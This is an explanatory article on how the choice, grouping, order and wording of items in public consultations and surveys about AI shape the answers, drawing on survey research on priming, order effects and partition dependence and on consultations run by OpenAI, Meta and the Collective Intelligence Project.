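# How the categories, order and wording of AI questions affect public input

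## What a consultation taxonomy is and how it can change answers

A public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) gathers the views of people outside an organisation on what AI systems should do or which of their risks matter most. Companies draw on such consultations when they write rules for chatbots, and governments cite survey results in their AI strategies. Before anybody can answer, someone has to list the issues, sort them into categories, label them, write a statement or question for each and order them. The result is a consultation taxonomy, or issue map, and each question or statement in it is an item. The public rarely takes part in this stage. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys on AI and found that 38 had no participant feedback on the design.

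In an invented example, a company wants to know how its chatbot should behave in delicate conversations, so it asks people to agree or disagree with five statements.

| Order | Category | Label | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protecting users | Emergencies | The chatbot should alert the emergency services when a user seems to be in danger. |
| 2 | Protecting users | Health | The chatbot should send users to a doctor rather than discuss a diagnosis. |
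| 3 | Protecting users | Companionship | The chatbot should discourage users from relying on it for friendship. |
| 4 | Respecting users | Privacy | The chatbot should never pass on what a user has told it. |
| 5 | Respecting users | Politics | The chatbot should argue for any political position a user asks for. |

Participants cannot use these statements to say that the chatbot should treat children differently, or that its electricity use matters more than its politeness, because no item covers those issues. The first category heading presents a call to the emergency services as protection. Placing the same statement under "Monitoring users", next to the one on privacy, would present the call as monitoring instead. The order also means that every participant thinks about a person in danger before thinking about privacy.

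OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation in which about 1,000 people, living in 19 countries, each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible chatbot replies to each. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the company's Model Spec, its published document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers had picked the prompts, and they list as a limitation that this choice "shaped the feedback". The 80% figure therefore applies only to that set of prompts, and a set with more political requests would probably have produced a lower figure from the same people.

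Consultations come in several formats. A survey puts fixed questions to a sample of people, who usually answer once and alone. In statement voting, participants react to short statements and can often add their own, as they did in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment in drafting a chatbot's rules from public votes. Ranking exercises are similar. In *AI Risk Prioritization*, which the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran with OpenAI in June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public". In a budget allocation, each participant divides a sum of money or points among categories such as privacy and jobs.

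A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people, asks them to discuss the issues, and then surveys them again. Meta held one on chatbots in October 2023 with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024). More than 1,500 people in four countries took part. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the poll, describes a series of proposals under two themes. A government or company can also hold a written consultation, in which it publishes a document with numbered questions and invites anyone to reply at length. People tend to write about what the questions cover, even though they may write what they like.

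### Agenda-setting, priming, framing and order effects

Much of the vocabulary for describing a taxonomy's influence comes from research on the news. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) defines agenda-setting as a strong correlation between the emphasis that media place on an issue and the importance that audiences attach to it. *Agenda‐Setting, Priming, and Framing* (Moy, Tewksbury and Rinke, 2016) makes the causal claim, which matters more to a designer, that more coverage leads people to see an issue as more important. Priming is a change in the standards by which people judge something, as when voters who have watched a week of economic news judge a president by the economy. Framing is a change in judgement that comes from how someone describes an issue. Survey researchers add a fourth term, the order effect, for a change in answers caused by what participants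 saw or answered earlier.

All of these effects could occur in the chatbot consultation above. Three of its five items concern the user's safety, so agenda-setting may lead a participant who must name the most important issue at the end to choose safety simply because it took up most of the list. If the company then asks how well it runs its chatbot, the items may have primed people to judge it by its safety record when they would otherwise have thought of accuracy. Framing could affect the results if the designer told some participants that nine in ten emergency alerts are justified and others that one in ten is a false alarm. Support may differ between the two groups even though the fact is the same. An order effect would appear if people who had just approved of the alerts became less willing to agree that the chatbot should "never" pass anything on.

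The same event can be both an order effect and priming, because "order effect" refers to what the designer moved and "priming" to what then happened in the participant's mind. Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish framing more sharply from the other two media effects, agenda-setting and priming. Those two affect whether people think about an issue, because emphasis makes an idea easier to recall. Framing affects how people interpret the issue, by leading them to see an idea they may already have as relevant to it. They suspect that framing requires closer attention from the audience, while mere exposure may be enough for agenda-setting, though they call the evidence mixed. If they are right, a participant who rushes through a consultation will miss the careful descriptions but still absorb the emphasis of the list.

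They also complain that many supposed framing studies change the content of a message along with its presentation. The mistake is easy to make in a consultation. If "alert the emergency services" becomes "report the user to the authorities", support may well fall, but "the authorities" could include the immigration office, so people who change their answer may be answering a different question.

### Why answers can move at all

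Psychologists often divide answering a question into steps. In the version Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski published in 1988, a person decides what the question is about, searches memory for relevant thoughts, combines them into a judgement, and fits that judgement to the available answers.

A participant responding to the statement on emergencies must first decide whether "in danger" covers only suicide or perhaps also a violent partner or an unpaid loan. Then something comes to mind, maybe a news story about a teenager or a bad experience with the police. The participant weighs these up and must reduce the result to "agree" or "disagree". A definition can change how the participant interprets the statement, an earlier item can change what comes to mind, and the lack of an "it depends" option can change the final answer. Even interpreting the question goes wrong more often than designers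 expect. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a British study in which researchers asked 246 respondents what proportion of their evening viewing went on news programmes, and only one knew how to work out a proportion.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) sets out to replace the standard picture, in which people hold firm views and a question simply records them. It cites American interviews in which researchers put identical questions to the same people six months apart. Only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, when about 30% would have done so by chance. If the standard picture were right, the effects described above would matter little to a designer, because misunderstandings would add some noise and a large sample would average much of it away.

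Political scientists already had two explanations for why people's survey answers are unstable. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on the issues they are asked about and pick an answer almost at random to be polite. Christopher Achen and others replied that true attitudes are stable but vague questions record them badly. Zaller and Feldman find both explanations inadequate. Converse's thesis fits poorly with people who talk about an issue at length and with feeling when given the chance. Measurement error makes up half or more of the variation in typical answers, and calling that much variation "error" hardly explains it.

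Their own account starts from what they call considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side of an issue. It has three axioms. The first is that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. The second is that people answer a question by averaging the considerations that are salient at that moment. The third is that salience depends partly on chance, but considerations people have thought about recently are more likely to be salient.

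If 80% of a woman's considerations about emergency alerts favour them and 20% oppose them, and she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she would agree in 80% of interviews over the long run. The probability that she would give the same answer in any two interviews is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, even if she never changes her mind. If putting the privacy item first doubles the chance that an opposing consideration comes to mind, from 20% to 40%, support among people like her would drop by 20 points, to 60%. The change in order would not affect the answer of someone whose considerations all point the same way.

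The evidence for the theory is decent, if indirect. In a 1987 pilot study, interviewers asked people about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and also what came to mind. When people had to stop and think before answering, roughly three quarters showed some conflict on each issue. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because schools were in crisis, but in June wanted it cut because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The thoughts people reported just after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70, though Zaller and Feldman concede this doesn't prove the thoughts caused the answers. They also cite experiments by Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions shifted answers by 19 points on average among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and thought it important, and not at all among everyone else.

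The older view still has some support, however. Zaller and Feldman's model implies that each person has a fairly steady central tendency, which is what the believers in true attitudes had found in their data. Converse may also be right about obscure issues. Kalton and Schuman report that 30% of Americans offered an opinion when asked about proposed laws that hardly any of them could have heard of, and that an explicit "no opinion" option cut this to 10% or less. Some questions about chatbot design are probably closer to those obscure laws than to familiar issues like welfare or schools.

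In practice, it is safest to treat consultation responses as reported preferences, meaning the answers people gave in one format, which might have differed in another. Philosophers disagree about whether a preference formed on the spot deserves less weight than a settled one.

### How a split-ballot experiment isolates an effect

A researcher can test whether a feature of the taxonomy affects answers by running a split-ballot experiment, which randomly divides participants into groups and gives each group a version that differs only in that feature. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, politics and everything else, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the feature. The design fails if two features change together. For example, if a consultation rewords an item and also moves it to the top, researchers can't tell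 which change affected the answers.

In a well-known example from the Cold War, 37% of Americans in one group were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States when asked outright. The other group was first asked whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia, which most of them favoured. 73% of this group then said yes to the communist reporters, presumably because they were now thinking about fairness.

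The effect is 36 percentage points, the difference between the two figures. Support also doubled, but so would support that rose from 2% to 4%. Because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, at least 36 in every 100 people would have answered differently in the other version.

Smaller gaps need a check against chance. For two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂, in which shares p₁ and p₂ agree, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

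1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

With opinion near an even split, that comes to about 6 points with 500 people in each group and about 14 with 100 in each. A consultation of 1,000 people can therefore detect a large effect of order or wording, but a gap of 3 points could easily be due to chance, and failing to find a gap is weak evidence that none exists. Even a small shift can matter, since a move from 48% to 52% turns a minority into a majority.

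A split ballot cannot identify the better version of a question. Kalton and Schuman explain that a researcher can check someone's reported wage against a payslip, but an opinion has no outside record to compare it with, so the experiment tests only whether the two versions agree. They also report many experiments on question order that found no effect, even between closely related questions. A distortion often cancels out when researchers compare groups in the same survey, such as men and women, but Kalton and Schuman found exceptions, so it is not safe to assume that it will.

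### Two errors in reading the results

In *Method and Meaning in Polls and Surveys*, Schuman (2008), a sociologist who ran hundreds of these experiments, warned against what he called "survey fundamentalism", which takes the distribution of answers literally, and the opposite mistake, "survey cynicism", which assumes that a clever investigator can get any answer.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey, 9% of respondents were more excited than concerned about AI, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% took the middle option. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. The 9% and 34% figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different questions. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in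 all five surveys, and that shared result is much more reliable than any of the percentages. The gap between 9% and 34% doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the surveys also differed in their dates and in how they reached people.

Schuman's practice suggests a way to avoid both errors. In Schuman (2012), *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, he recalls that the Michigan Society for Medical Research asked him to survey public support for using animals from pounds in experiments. He agreed on condition that an opponent help to write the questionnaire. The two sides settled most of the wording but could not agree on two points, so he ran both versions as split ballots. The wording made little difference on one point but clearly mattered on the other, and the two sides had to work out together how to report that difference.

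## Choosing which issues to ask about

Schuman's two sides argued over wording, but the medical society that wanted the survey chose the subject. Sponsors of AI consultations also tend to set the scope before anyone drafts a question. The list of issues may come from a document the sponsor already has, experts, earlier surveys or the news. *Writing Survey Questions* describes how staff at Pew Research Center consider current events and what will be relevant to the public, policymakers and the media, and how they repeat old questions to track trends. Both practices favour issues that already have a public profile. Repetition is a particular problem in a subject that changes as fast as AI, because every question kept from 2022 takes the place of one about something newer.

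The issues professionals choose to ask about can differ considerably from those the public would choose. *Opinion polling and the measurement of Americans' attitudes regarding education* compares the questions asked in an American poll on schools from 1969 to 2013 with the problems respondents named as the biggest facing schools. The issues that pollsters covered most were typically not the ones respondents named. This doesn't prove that the pollsters chose badly, since a complicated policy may need more questions than a familiar complaint. But the poll's questions were a poor guide to what Americans worried about.

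Some omissions come from the consultation's scope. A consultation on how a chatbot should behave leaves out whether the company should build the chatbot and who profits from it. A participant who cares about those issues can raise them only in a comment box, if there is one, or in a new statement, which moderators may remove as out of scope. A narrow scope is often reasonable, because a company can rewrite its chatbot's rules but not national energy policy. However, it is misleading for the company to then present the results as the public's priorities for AI.

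### Evidence from the news

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study of agenda-setting, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, in 1972. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians said. For the main campaign issues, the correlation between the voters' answers and how much their news sources emphasized each issue was about 0.97. McCombs and Shaw argued that readers learn how much importance to attach to an issue from the amount of information in a story and the story's position. A list of consultation items also gives participants these cues, through the amount of information on each issue and the order of the issues.

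A correlation can't show that the coverage caused the concern. Editors may have been following their readers, or both may have been reacting to the same events, since the Vietnam War would have worried people whatever the papers printed. The comparison also pools all the voters, so it doesn't show whether those who read more about an issue worried more about it. Asking people what they read or watch doesn't solve the problem, because biases in these self-reports can create artificial correlations with political opinions, as Bartels warns in *Messages Received*.

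Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, used experiments instead. They thought the many studies that copied McCombs and Shaw had produced "considerable confusion", partly over which way the influence ran. So they edited television newscasts, showed different versions to different groups over several days, and asked viewers about national problems before and after. Viewers who saw added stories about weaknesses in American defence moved defence from sixth to second place among eight problems, while its position hardly changed in the control group. Viewers also gave the problems featured in the news more weight when they judged the president, which is the priming effect described earlier. *News That Matters*, by Iyengar and Kinder, reports a longer series of such experiments with the same main result.

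These experiments show causation but, as Bartels also points out, their external validity is weak, meaning the results may not hold outside the experiment. At home people can change the channel or talk during the news, and the effect may fade within weeks. This matters less for a consultation than for media research, because consultation participants are also in an artificial setting, reading what somebody has put in front of them, and the effect is a problem even if it lasts only until the final question. But ten minutes of agreeing and disagreeing is much less exposure than several evenings of news and may have less effect, so better evidence has to come from questionnaires themselves.

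### What people pick from a list and what they volunteer

A closed question offers a list of answers, and an open question lets people answer in their own words. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested how far a list could move opinion. They asked one random group of Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. They gave another group four problems to choose from (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution) and told them they could name a different one. About 2% of the first group named one of the four, compared with 60% of the second.

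Schuman and Scott had picked those four issues because hardly anyone mentioned them, so the experiment shows how a badly chosen list can distort answers. Inviting people to name something else gave little protection against this, which is a concern for any survey that relies on an "other" box.

Pew ran the same kind of test with a more sensible list after the 2008 presidential election, asking voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Of those offered a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, while 35% of those offered no list volunteered it. Only 8% of the people who heard the list gave an answer outside it, compared with 43% of those who answered freely. The economy ranked first among the five issues in both versions, but the list inflated its share and hid most of the less common concerns.

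The usual remedy is to build the list from people's own answers, but this works only partly. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments by Schuman and Stanley Presser on what people most want in a job. The first closed version offered five answers, and all but 1% of people chose one of them. In the open version, nearly 60% gave answers that fitted none of the five, such as pleasant work or good conditions. In the closed version, 59.1% chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, while only 21.3% of the open answers fell into the nearest category, stimulating work. The figures for advancement were 17.2% and 1.8%. Schuman and Presser then rebuilt the list from the open answers and repeated the experiment. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and differences remained even on the answers that the two versions shared.

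The format also changed comparisons between groups. In the first experiment, men were more likely than women to value pay and advancement when respondents chose from the list, but not when they answered in their own words. A company comparing men's and women's priorities for AI could therefore report a difference that depends on the list it used.

Lists seem to work in at least two ways. They remind people of issues they would have endorsed but didn't think of, and they suggest which answers are acceptable. The reminders can be useful. In another experiment, described on the online textbook page *other problems with polls*, Schuman and Presser asked what children most need to learn to prepare for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% volunteered it without the list. Many of the others probably valued independent thought but took it for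 granted, or gave a vaguer answer that a coder put in another category.

### Why the open answer is not simply the true one

One old objection to open questions is that they measure how articulate people are. The political scientist John Geer tested this in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (1988). He found that almost everyone answered such questions, and the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular topic rather than unable to reply. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), he used an experiment to check whether the answers reflect people's important concerns, and concluded that on balance they do.

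These tests are a good reason to use open questions more often. But people may still care about an issue they leave out, and the wording of an open question can still influence the answers. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly gave each of 906 American adults one of four open questions, with no list of issues to choose from. The table shows the share who first named the economy or unemployment, and the share who first named global warming or the environment.

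| Question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nobody acts to stop it | 10% | 25% |

The last version also replaced "important" with "serious", so Yeager and colleagues tested that change separately and found it made little difference when the question was about the country today. A telephone survey of 1,005 people repeated the main result, with mentions of the environment rising from 2% under the traditional question to 21% under the last version. People also took future problems seriously, since 76% wanted the federal government to put a lot or a great deal of effort into them.

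The same thing would probably happen with AI. "What is the most important problem that AI is causing in this country today?" invites answers about jobs, scams and schoolwork. "What is the most serious problem that AI will cause the world if nothing is done?" makes it much easier for somebody worried about losing control of AI to raise that concern. An organisation could choose either question, print the answers word for word, and truthfully say that it had suggested none of them. Yeager and colleagues recommend asking both kinds of question, and a consultation on AI has at least as much reason to do so.

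A coder must also classify open answers, deciding, for example, whether "I want to get on" belongs with promotion or with pay. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one. Such a question needs a good list of answers, and Singer and Couper (2017) describe ways to develop one in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*. One is to put an open question to a random sample before writing the main survey, which reaches a wider range of people than a few interviews would. Another, which Schuman suggested, is to talk first to groups at both extremes of a controversy. For AI, that might mean people who want to halt its development and people who want no new rules. Interviews conducted by an AI system could make the open stage cheaper, but they bring their own problems.

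Singer and Couper also revive Schuman's "random probe", in which a survey asks a randomly chosen subset of respondents to explain the answer they picked. If people who chose "privacy" from a list say they meant scams, the designer needs another item.

Designers can give the open and closed versions of a question to separate random groups and report both results. If an issue ranks high in both, the designer has good evidence that people care about it. An issue that ranks high only when it is listed may still matter, but the report should say that people chose it from a list, not that they raised it themselves.

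### Whether one AI risk crowds out another

Designers also have to decide whether to include issues that some people consider a distraction. Some critics argue that the debate about human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, adding an item on extinction could lower the concern participants report about the other issues.

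*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

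Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great the impact would be if they happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
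| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up by one point. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and adjusted for that number, because with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. Both increases in the first row remained significant after the adjustment, as did the 0.18 in the second. A second measure of existential capability in Study 3, on a ten-point scale, rose by 0.31, but this increase was not significant after the adjustment. The headlines therefore made existential risk seem more plausible, and may have done the same, slightly, for immediate harms. In Study 3, participants in every group rated immediate harms above existential ones on capability and likelihood.

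The fall of 0.42 in the last row is the only result that fits the critics' view. Its adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Study 3 was larger and found no significant effect, so chance is a plausible explanation. But Study 3 also differed in ways that could have affected the result. Its participants were all American, and they rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated only one from each category. People who have just rated both extinction and bias may answer differently from people who see only one of them. The paper's title is accurate about capability and likelihood but slightly overstates the evidence on impact.

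For a designer, the form of the answer matters more than that one coefficient. On a rating scale, a participant can be very worried about everything, so concern about one risk needn't reduce concern about another. If the consultation asks participants to choose the most important issue or divide 100 points among issues, one issue can gain only if others lose. If ten in every hundred participants switch their choice to extinction, the other issues lose ten choices in total, even if nobody has become less worried about bias. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, but they used the ratings to test the distraction argument. Their results are a reasonable basis for including existential risk in a questionnaire made of ratings, but they provide little evidence about how including it would affect which issue participants choose as most important.

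### When an existing document sets the agenda

OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec shows how a document can set the scope of a consultation even when participants don't read it. OpenAI's researchers chose prompts that related to the Spec and whose ideal reply people might reasonably disagree about, rather than asking for comments on the whole document. OpenAI also generated four replies to each prompt, three to cover a range of realistic opinions and the fourth with its model GPT-4o.

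Participants had more freedom than in a simple vote because they explained their rankings and wrote their own criteria for a good reply. But they couldn't supply prompts, so someone who thought chatbots should never work for the police could say so only if one of the company's prompts came close to the subject.

The analysis narrowed the scope again. OpenAI looked for places where participants disagreed with the AI model that applied the Spec, and turned the largest disagreements into proposed amendments. In one method, a reasoning model drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a model checked against participants' written reasons. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Both methods began with disagreements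 over the Spec, so neither was designed to find an issue missing from both the Spec and the prompts.

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. In the clarifications, participants wanted what the Spec was already meant to say, but its text was ambiguous. OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version of the Spec, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". It was less likely to adopt proposals that affected the rules at the top of the Spec's hierarchy. Its internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against the company's safety policy, changes already under way, and risks not visible in a single conversation.

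Political persuasion can pose risks that a single request doesn't reveal. A person who ranks replies to one request for a campaign message may sensibly favour the most helpful reply, but OpenAI also has to consider what happens when somebody requests a million messages, each tailored to a different voter. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged such cases in isolation and judged erotica without weighing children's safety. It calls for more deliberation before consequential changes.

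That caution is reasonable, but the gap came partly from the choice of prompts. OpenAI could have described the million messages to participants and asked what the rule should be. Instead, the company raised the issue during internal review, where it could overrule preferences that people had formed without hearing about the issue. A designer who expects to reject answers on certain grounds can avoid this by including those grounds in the consultation.

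Starting from the Spec had the advantage of tying people's answers to sentences that OpenAI could edit. Asking without a starting text might have produced a long list of wishes that nobody was responsible for acting on. OpenAI has also published the data, so outsiders can check which subjects the prompts covered. However, it did not show participants the final proposals, so they had no chance to say that the company had misread them or that something important was missing.

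## Dividing the issues into categories

Whether a designer groups the same issues under three broad headings or ten narrow ones can change the result, especially when participants have to divide a fixed amount of money, points or probability. People tend to spread the amount over whatever categories they see, so an issue split into three categories usually gets more in total than the same issue in one. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

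Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) describe the best-known experiments in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*. In one, participants divided a hypothetical donation among an international charity fund and four local ones. Participants who saw all five funds side by side gave the international fund 21% on average, while those who saw the four local funds nested under a single "local" heading gave it 55%. In another, students spread a fixed number of free lunches over the academic year, and put more of them in the autumn when the form listed the two halves of the autumn term separately.

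### A pull towards equal shares

Both charity figures are close to an equal split, which would be 20% with five categories and 50% with two. The usual explanation is that an allocation is a compromise. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, describe it as a compromise between what people want for its own sake and a general tendency to give every option the same amount. That tendency may come from a sense of fairness, or from having no better idea. Someone who knows nothing about the ten candidates in a contest will reasonably give each a one-in-ten chance of winning, and someone who has never thought about AI and elections may likewise give that topic an equal share of a budget.

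Equal splits are common. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) reports polls that asked people how they would ideally divide a public budget. With four categories, the most common answer was 25% each (128 responses), followed by 40% for one category and 20% for each of the others (96). With three categories, the most common answer was 40%, 30% and 30% (445 responses), which is as near to equal as multiples of ten allow. These answers don't prove that the categories influenced anyone, because some people may want equal shares. To find out, a researcher has to regroup the options and see whether the shares change.

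Fox and colleagues ran an experiment on university financial aid, and Xing and colleagues repeated it with 121 people at Wesleyan University in Connecticut, most of them students. Participants advised the aid office on what percentage of its budget should go to applicants in each of six income brackets, and were told they could give any bracket 0% or 100%. They were randomly assigned to see brackets that divided up either the incomes below $75,000 or the incomes above it.

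| Brackets in the first version | Average share | Brackets in the second version | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 or less | 32.6% | $75,000 or less | 49.4% |
| $15,000 to $30,000 | 22.6% | $75,000 to $85,000 | 22.5% |
| $30,000 to $45,000 | 17.5% | $85,000 to $100,000 | 13.7% |
| $45,000 to $60,000 | 13.2% | $100,000 to $120,000 | 7.5% |
| $60,000 to $75,000 | 8.8% | $120,000 to $145,000 | 4.7% |
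| More than $75,000 | 5.3% | More than $145,000 | 2.2% |

Families with incomes of $75,000 or less got 94.7% of the money in the first version (the sum of its first five rows) and 49.4% in the second. The original experiment produced almost the same figures, 95.9% and 47.7%.

In both versions, participants gave the most to the poorest bracket listed and less to each bracket above it, so a pull towards equal shares can't be the whole explanation. They seem to have followed the principle that poorer families need more help, but judged who was poorer by a bracket's place in the list as well as by its income. Families earning $75,000 to $85,000 got 22.5% when their bracket came second of six, but when everyone above $75,000 was grouped into the last bracket, that whole bracket got 5.3%. Participants in an AI consultation may do the same if they rank the categories and then give less money to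 each one down the ranking.

Participants might have assumed that the aid office drew the brackets where most of its applicants are, in which case following the brackets would be sensible. Xing and colleagues tested this with another 98 people, who saw both sets of brackets side by side and used the last digit of their student number to find out which set to fill in, so they could see that the choice was arbitrary. Families on $75,000 or less still got 93.0% in one version and 51.7% in the other. The gap was 41.3 points, compared with 45.3 in the first experiment. That difference could easily be due to chance, although Xing and colleagues advise caution because they didn't randomly assign people between the two experiments.

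A note telling participants that the categories are only one possible grouping is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The charitable reading may still partly apply to AI. Everyone knows what an income of $40,000 is, but some participants may not know what "catastrophic risk" covers. If they see it divided into engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control, they may learn what it means and then have good reason to give it more money.

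Xing and colleagues had to exclude 27 people, about one in ten participants, because their percentages didn't add up to 100. A form that keeps a running total would have prevented most of these exclusions.

### Whether expertise or strong opinions protect people

Fox and colleagues reported that partition dependence was weaker among people with more relevant experience and among those with stronger preferences. If that holds for AI, a designer could worry less about the effect of categories when consulting specialists or campaigners than when consulting the general public.

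Later evidence from Wesleyan is less reassuring. Xing and colleagues chose the university partly because its community had strong views on financial aid. In 2013 it began considering some applicants' ability to pay, and students demonstrated. More than half of the study's participants received aid. These recipients gave slightly more to poorer families, but the brackets affected them about as much as they affected other participants. Receiving aid is only a rough sign of a strong opinion, so this result doesn't refute the original finding about preferences.

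Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the original experiments with 607 Americans online but did not reproduce the finding about experience. In one experiment, people chose wines from a grouped list. The grouping again influenced their choices, but knowing more about wine made no detectable difference. The original experiment had measured expertise by how many bottles people drank, which may be a weak measure.

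### Where the effect is weaker or missing

Li's replications also suggest that the original experiments overestimated the effect. Cohen's d measures an effect as the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. For financial aid, d fell from 3.54 in the original to 2.12, which is still very large. For the charities, it fell from 1.34 to 0.43. The original charity experiment had a small sample, and its estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 2.12.

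Part of the fall may come from changes to the materials. *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), published by Peer Community in Registered Reports, contains reviews of Li's plan. One reviewer, Leonardo Cohen, objected that the plan replaced charities in Durham, North Carolina, with American charities in general, because people may feel more loyalty to their town than to their country. Cohen also expected most participants to misunderstand the nested form, which had them divide 100% between international and national funds and then another 100% among the national funds. Participants who don't realize that the second 100% is part of the first can't express their preferences accurately. A designer who nests categories could avoid this by having the second set of figures add up to the amount already given to the category being divided.

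Fox and colleagues also found that people's choice of sweets depended on how the experimenters divided the varieties among bowls. Reichelson, Zax, Bass and colleagues (2018), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, tested this in three experiments with 300 people and found no clear evidence of it, even though one experiment followed the original closely. Li didn't repeat the sweets experiment, so Li's work doesn't overturn these results.

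Nobody has explained these failures convincingly. Most people know which sweets they like, which might have protected them from the effect, but Xing and colleagues say that none of the known protective factors seemed to account for the result. The large and repeatable effects come from tasks in which adults fill in percentages next to written categories, which is also the format of a budget exercise on AI.

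Probability judgements fall in between. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four studies from 2003 as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data. The 603 American participants judged how likely various events were. Half read questions that suggested two outcomes, such as whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. The other half read questions that suggested a longer list, such as whether the hottest day next week would be Sunday. Someone with no idea might answer 50% to the first question and one in seven to the second.

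| Event | Average with two outcomes suggested | Average with a longer list suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse title against six other teams | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| IBM's share price rises more than 29 others | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| An applicant gets a job offered to 10 people in 100 | 59.9% | 47.5% |

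The weekday question provides the most persuasive evidence. Five days out of seven is more than half, so the theory predicts that answers will rise when people think of separate days, and they did. This rules out the objection that thinking of a list simply makes people more doubtful. The lacrosse result was significant on one test but not on another, and the IBM result was not significant on either. In the fourth study, people chose between a certain $10 and a bet on IBM that paid $50, and the wording had no detectable effect on how many took the bet. Ding and Feldman count three of the four studies as successful, mostly with weaker effects than in 2003.

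The same thing could happen in a survey about the likelihood of AI risks. "Will job losses be the biggest problem AI causes by 2035?" suggests a yes or no, while "Will the biggest problem AI causes by 2035 be job losses?" brings other possible problems to mind. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) list partition dependence among the biases that make it hard to believe people calculate with exact probabilities. They propose that people instead judge from a sample of the possibilities. This resembles Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer opinion questions from the considerations that happen to be salient.

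### Views on how wealth should be shared

The evidence closest to public policy comes from *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* (Bogard, West and Fox, 2026), which asked 165 Americans how wealth should ideally be divided among five groups of the population. Some participants saw five equal fifths, and on average they wanted the richest fifth to have 27% of the wealth. Others saw the richest fifth split into three of the five groups, and they gave it 48% in total. A reader who saw only the 48% figure might conclude that Americans are comfortable with a great deal of inequality.

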